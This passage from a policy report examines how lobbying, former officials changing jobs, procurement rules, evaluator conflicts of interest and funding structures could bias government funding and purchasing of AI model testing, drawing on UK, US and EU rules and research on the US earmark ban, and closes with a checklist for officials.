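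The administration has not provided them. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since the tests may reveal ways to attack computer systems or make weapons. But the government could publish the standard terms, the list of participating companies and each company's comments on the drafts without disclosing any test questions.

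## Rules meant to limit unfair influence and how well they work

Publishing the standard terms of testing agreements would help outsiders see whether one developer had won easier treatment than another. Governments already have other safeguards, which apply at different stages. Disclosure rules and waiting periods for former officials matter most while officials are setting budgets and writing requirements. Peer review, competitive tendering and limits on direct awards matter when officials choose who gets the money. Conflict-of-interest checks apply during testing, and multi-year funding protects the testing body between budgets.

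### Lobbyists outside the British register

Britain's Lobbying Act of 2014 created a public register of consultant lobbyists, who work for paying clients. The Act doesn't cover in-house lobbyists, so an AI developer's own policy staff can ask a minister to fund testing without registering. It also exempts consultants whose turnover is below the £90,000 threshold for value-added tax.

The collapse of the finance company Greensill Capital showed how much the Act leaves out. David Cameron, a former prime minister who worked for the company, had lobbied ministers and officials in 2020 for access to a Covid lending scheme. *Lobbying and Influence*, a House of Commons committee report, notes that Greensill's lobbying did not breach the Act.

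Estimates of the register's coverage vary. It captures only 4 to 6 percent of lobbying, according to *A trustworthy government must embrace openness*, an October 2026 article by the chair of the Ethics and Integrity Commission, the UK government's ethics watchdog. Wingate reports in *'Wholly inadequate' lobbying register must cover foreign firms, watchdog says* that consultants make up about 20 percent of lobbyists. Both figures are rough because nobody keeps a list of unregistered lobbyists, but they suggest that the register misses most lobbying.

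In July 2026 the commission proposed a register of all lobbying, including attempts to influence procurement. It would cover contact with special advisers and with officials down to director level, two ranks below the head of a department. Allott (2026) reported in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* that government would refuse lobbying meetings with unregistered organisations. Departments would also disclose lobbying by WhatsApp. The maximum fine would rise from £7,500 to £75,000, which is still small for a company like Anthropic, which declares about $2 million of lobbying in Washington each quarter.

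Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) points out that charities would have to register too. The rules would therefore treat AI safety campaigners and AI companies alike, though small organisations would pay lower fees.

The government has made little visible progress. A minister's letter in June 2026 promised responses to the commission's reports within about six weeks, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). Fifteen weeks after the lobbying report, the commission's chair, Doug Chalmers, was still urging the prime minister to act and warning that reform had lost momentum. A narrower bill from Baroness Hayter, a member of the House of Lords, would add in-house lobbyists to the existing register, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lobbying Transparency (In-house Lobbyists) Bill [HL] 2026-27* (2026). Bills like this rarely become law without government support.

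There is a reasonable case for leaving the register of consultant lobbyists as it is, but it depends on ministers publishing better disclosures than they do at present. Harry Rich, as registrar, told MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament that ministers' own disclosures could cover in-house lobbyists if they were good enough. Transparency International UK found that common descriptions of ministers' meetings in 2025 included "to discuss the industrial strategy", from which an outsider can learn almost nothing.

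The commission's plan would have revealed the business adviser Varun Chandra's meetings with technology executives. Disclosure would be even more useful if lobbyists had to state which decision they wanted and how much money they had asked for.

American law has a gap for career staff, but it covers in-house lobbyists and carries civil fines of up to $200,000. The EU's register also covers in-house lobbyists, but only when they lobby EU institutions, and freedom of information requests to national governments often fail. Vidal (2025) and a colleague asked seven European governments for records of meetings with large technology companies about AI. Britain's DSIT refused, citing the cost. Denmark's digital ministry said that nobody had taken minutes, and a disclosure law can't help much when officials keep no record.

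### When officials change sides

A former official may know what a department plans to buy and who will decide. US law bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for one year after they leave. Those who held the highest posts may not lobby senior leaders anywhere in the executive branch for two years. Any official who worked on a particular contract may never represent someone else to the government about it. But a former official can advise a company privately on whom to approach and what to say.

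Officials who come from industry face a shorter restriction, which normally keeps them out of contracts and similar matters involving a former employer for a year unless their agency allows them to take part. This rule would affect a CAISI tester hired from an AI developer, but not one who expected to join a developer later and wanted to stay on good terms with it. A separate rule requires officials to step aside from matters involving a company once they start looking for a job there.

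In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules normally stop former ministers from lobbying the government for two years. The committee that advised on appointments under these rules closed in October 2025, and its work passed to several bodies, according to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026). Wingate reported that eight bodies now share the work without enough coordination.

Enforcement is the larger problem. The government has introduced some financial sanctions, but the commission still found that the rules lacked meaningful penalties. It heard that only criminal sanctions would make the rules enforceable. It suggested looking at penalties for employers as well, and naming people and companies that seriously broke the rules.

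The commission also worried that tougher rules would deter talented people from joining government. Spotlight on Corruption replied that the government arguably shouldn't employ people who are put off by clear rules. This argument applies better to ministers than to AI researchers, who already give up a lot of pay to work in government and might not come if they had to wait two years before returning to industry.

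There is some evidence that waiting periods restrict the use of valuable contacts. The study of Washington lobbyists found that lobbyists' revenue fell when a senator they knew left office. If contacts lose value as people leave their jobs, a former official's contacts should be worth less after a waiting period. But that doesn't show that waiting periods have changed who gets funding.

### Peer review and open competition

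In peer review, outside experts judge grant proposals on their merits. The US National Science Foundation usually sends a proposal to at least three reviewers and excludes anyone with a conflict of interest. But since August 2025, an executive order has required political appointees to review federal grants and agencies to treat peer review as advisory. An applicant with access to an appointee may therefore have another way to win funding.

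Excluding everyone with a connection also excludes useful expertise. Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area, and that the benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the bias. AI safety is a smaller field than medicine, so a panel with no personal connections might not understand the proposals. Peer review also begins only after officials and donors have chosen the topic, as they did in the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

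Britain's Procurement Act 2023 also aims to limit unfair influence before a contract goes out to tender. Officials may consult suppliers at this stage, but they must prevent those suppliers from gaining an unfair advantage. If they can't, they must exclude the supplier. Before most direct awards, officials must publish a notice stating the legal ground for the award. After announcing the award, they usually wait at least eight working days before signing.

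The notice lets a rival object, but only if the rival sees it in time and can afford a legal challenge. Rivals had only two weeks to object to DSIT's contract with the National Physical Laboratory. The Act also exempts some research contracts intended to benefit the public, and this exemption could cover part of UK AISI's work.

In the United States, the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires open competition unless an exception applies. Officials must usually publish their reasons for a sole-source contract within 14 days of awarding it. An urgent contract normally cannot last more than a year. The main gap for AI is the "other transaction" agreement, which the Pentagon used for its four awards to AI developers.

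Research on competition rules in procurement gives mixed results. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compared Italian public works above and below the contract value at which open auctions became compulsory. Officials with more freedom to choose the bidders hired the same firms more often, but the results were no worse. *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2023) found that giving Hungarian officials more freedom led to higher prices and less productive contractors. Repeated awards to one AI evaluator are therefore a good reason to compare its work with another evaluator's, but they don't prove favouritism.

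### The Senate's limit on sole-source awards

Section 8127 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's FY2027 defence bill, released on 16 November 2026, would limit the use of funds for non-competitive awards, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The committee objected to two Space Force programmes that went to SpaceX, one worth $4.16 billion for tracking moving targets from space and one worth $2.29 billion for a data network. It offered both programmes more money and wanted that money to bring in several suppliers.

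The limit is only a proposal, and the committee had not scheduled a debate on the bill when it appeared. The bill funds the Defense Department, so the limit would not apply to CAISI's contracts. A spending bill can enforce such a limit more directly than a general policy because it controls the money, but Congress usually has to renew these provisions every year. This gives companies that want a share of the work a reason to lobby for the limit each year, and SpaceX a reason to lobby against it.

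### Evaluators who work for the companies they test

Conflict-of-interest rules mainly concern officials who own shares in a bidder or have relatives there, so they often don't cover evaluators such as Irregular, which has worked for both developers and the British government. Britain's Procurement Act requires departments to assess the conflicts of ministers and people working on a purchase, but not whether a winning evaluator depends on the companies it will test. DSIT would need to deal with that in the contract.

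American procurement rules cover three kinds of organisational conflicts of interest: a bidder has information its rivals lack, a contractor has written the rules for a competition it wants to enter, or a contractor's other interests could affect its judgement. Scale AI would raise the third concern if it tested models made by its part-owner Meta, or by Meta's rivals. But agencies can waive the rules, which don't cover unpaid testing agreements.

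The EU has the clearest rule for AI evaluators. Under its AI Act, outside experts who evaluate general-purpose models for the European Commission must be independent of any AI provider. The rule may not cover contractors that only design the tests, even though their choices could decide which models pass. There is little evidence yet on whether the rule makes evaluations more reliable.

A total ban on evaluators with industry clients would be simple to enforce, but in early 2024 it might have left the UK AISI with nobody who had tested an unreleased model. In 2025, when 18 organisations bid for one of its contracts, the institute could perhaps have excluded half and still held a competition. Barring evaluators from testing a current client's model alone, and having a second team repeat a sample of their tests, would usually be enough.

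### What happened when Congress banned earmarks

Congress banned earmarks from 2011 to 2021. The ban is a useful test of whether closing one route to public money simply moves influence to another, because legislators still wanted projects for their districts and federal agencies still had money to distribute.

Mills and Kalaf-Hughes (2017), in *Exit Earmarks, Enter Lettermarks*, describe how legislators adapted to the ban on earmarks. A member could ask the appropriations committees to increase a programme's budget or add favourable wording to a bill or report. Once the programme had its money, the member could write to the agency and ask it to choose a project back home, a practice called lettermarking. Some members phoned instead. In 2011, months after the ban began, Representative Michele Bachmann, a leading critic of federal spending, wrote to the transportation secretary to ask for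 a $750,000 air-service grant for St. Cloud, Minnesota.

Lettermarking existed before the ban, though. Mills and Kalaf-Hughes also cite a 2010 investigation that found more than 1,500 letters from legislators to three departments about economic stimulus money. The use of report wording also predates the ban, since Hegde and Sampat's evidence on medical research comes from 1998 to 2008. After the ban, members could no longer use earmarks alongside these methods.

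The best test of letters from members of Congress came in March 2013, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to cut $633 million. The FAA planned to stop funding 173 air traffic control towers but allowed airports to appeal. Within a week, members of Congress had sent the agency and the Transportation Department more than 100 letters, and the FAA then spared 24 towers. One was in the Florida district of Alan Grayson, who had argued that the tower helped protect the airspace around Walt Disney World.

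The researchers compared the letters with the agency's estimates of each tower's costs and benefits. Their Good Authority article, *This is what will make it harder for Congress*, reports that the agency relied mostly on these estimates to decide which towers to keep. Letters made a difference only for borderline towers, and the agency treated the two parties alike. *Agency policy preferences, congressional letter-marking and the allocation of distributive policy benefits* (Mills, Kalaf-Hughes and MacDonald, 2015) concluded that letters gave members of Congress less influence than earmarks had.

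Letters may have worked better for small-airport grants. One legislator's letter had very little effect, but several letters raised an applicant's chance of a grant by almost 25 percent, according to Mills and Kalaf-Hughes. Part of that increase could be a selection effect, because legislators may join forces when an application is already strong.

Gordon (2017), in *Essays on the Political Economy of Intergovernmental Grants*, compared competitive federal grants to places that had received a large share of their 2009 grants as earmarks with those to places that had received a small share. If the earmark ban had reduced legislators' influence, competitive grants to the first group should have started falling faster after 2011.

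Grants to local governments in heavily earmarked districts were already falling relative to those in other districts before the 2011 earmark ban, and they continued on the same path afterward. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that the ban caused the decline. Members of the relevant House appropriations subcommittees did no better than other members after the ban, so Gordon found no sign that they had used their position to get around it.

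There are two likely explanations, which Gordon's data cannot separate. Legislators may have replaced earmarks with letters and calls, or earlier reforms may already have weakened earmarking. Congress required members to put their names to earmark requests from 2007 and to post the requests online from 2009. If those reforms caused the earlier decline, disclosure achieved more than the ban did.

Grants to state governments fell after the earmark ban, by 1.9 to 3.9 percent for every percentage point of a state's grants that had been earmarked. This drop is surprisingly large, because losing only the earmarked money would have reduced grants by about 1 percent for each point. Other changes probably contributed, so the estimate is better evidence that the ban had some effect than of how large the effect was.

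Some earmarks kept affecting funding after they ended. A 2005 highway law included over $20 billion of earmarks, which expired in 2009. But later laws gave each state the same share of highway money as the year before, and the starting shares included the old earmarks. *Institutional earmarks* (McLaughlin, 2023) found that states with more of these earmarks gained a growing advantage over what an up-to-date formula would have given them, and that this advantage lasted through 2020.

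The ban also moved some power to the president, whose appointees run the agencies. Mills and Kalaf-Hughes cite research finding that the Obama administration directed more money to swing states in 2012. New America's *Statement Supporting Re-Empowering Legislators' Authority to Direct Spending* argued for ending the ban partly because letters and calls were harder for the public to see. The evidence for this secrecy is stronger than the evidence that members kept all their influence.

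The lesson for AI testing is that agencies should record legislators' requests wherever they arrive. If a law stopped legislators from naming an evaluator in a spending bill, a legislator could still phone NIST to recommend one. Freedom of information law does not cover Congress, but researchers obtained the control-tower letters by requesting them from the agencies that received them. A phone call leaves no written record unless an official makes a note of it.

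### Funding that lasts more than a year

A testing body that needs a new budget every year has a reason to avoid angering the people who can cut its funding. Multi-year funding reduces that pressure. UK AISI's funding plan runs to 2029–30, though DSIT can revise it. CAISI depends on annual appropriations, and H.R. 9363 would not change that.

The Cures Act is encouraging because Congress eventually appropriated all the research money it had authorised. The highway formula shows that long-term funding can also preserve what earlier lobbying won. A body with guaranteed money has less reason to please a minister or a company, but also less reason to stop tests that have become useless. A fixed term with an independent review before renewal would be safer than either an annual budget or a permanent one.

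### Slower tests and less contact

Strict procurement rules can be too slow for AI testing. The June 2026 executive order proposed giving the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. A British open competition normally gives suppliers at least 25 days to bid, even when everything is online, and the buyer must then observe the eight-working-day wait before signing a contract. If the competition started on the first day of access, the buyer could not sign before the model's release, even if it scored the bids immediately.

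Governments can avoid much of this delay by choosing suppliers in advance. After the PPE scandal, Nye (2021), in *'VIP lane' shows urgent need for procurement reform*, recommended building supplier lists in normal times and pointed to Chile, which approves suppliers for emergency goods before a crisis. At least two of UK AISI's contracts under such lists drew plenty of bids, so using a list doesn't have to weaken competition. But new evaluators can't join a list unless officials reopen it regularly.

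Limits on contact between testers and developers are riskier, because testers need to ask how a model works, report dangerous results and check whether a fix has worked. If every technical call required public notice or legal approval, testers would probably make fewer calls, and developers might share less. A better rule would let testers talk freely about the model and keep a short record, but have different officials handle any discussion of budgets, contracts or the institute's remit.

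### A checklist for an official funding or buying AI tests

- Write down what you need to learn, by when and at roughly what cost before you meet suppliers or developers.
- Record every request about the money, including calls and texts from legislators or advisers. Note the amount or change they asked for.
- Ask someone with no stake in the contract to challenge each entry requirement, especially any demand for experience that only one or two firms have.
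- Invite several bids, from a prequalified list if time is short. If you make a direct award, name the capability that nobody else has and the alternatives you checked.
- Ask evaluators for their recent clients, investors and donors. Don't let one test a current client's model without a second team checking its work.
- If a supplier helps write the test standard, keep it out of the next competition or give its rivals the same information.
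- Set an end date for urgent contracts, and publish the final price and any extensions as well as the original award.
- Agree before testing starts who can see the results, who can delay publication and on what grounds.
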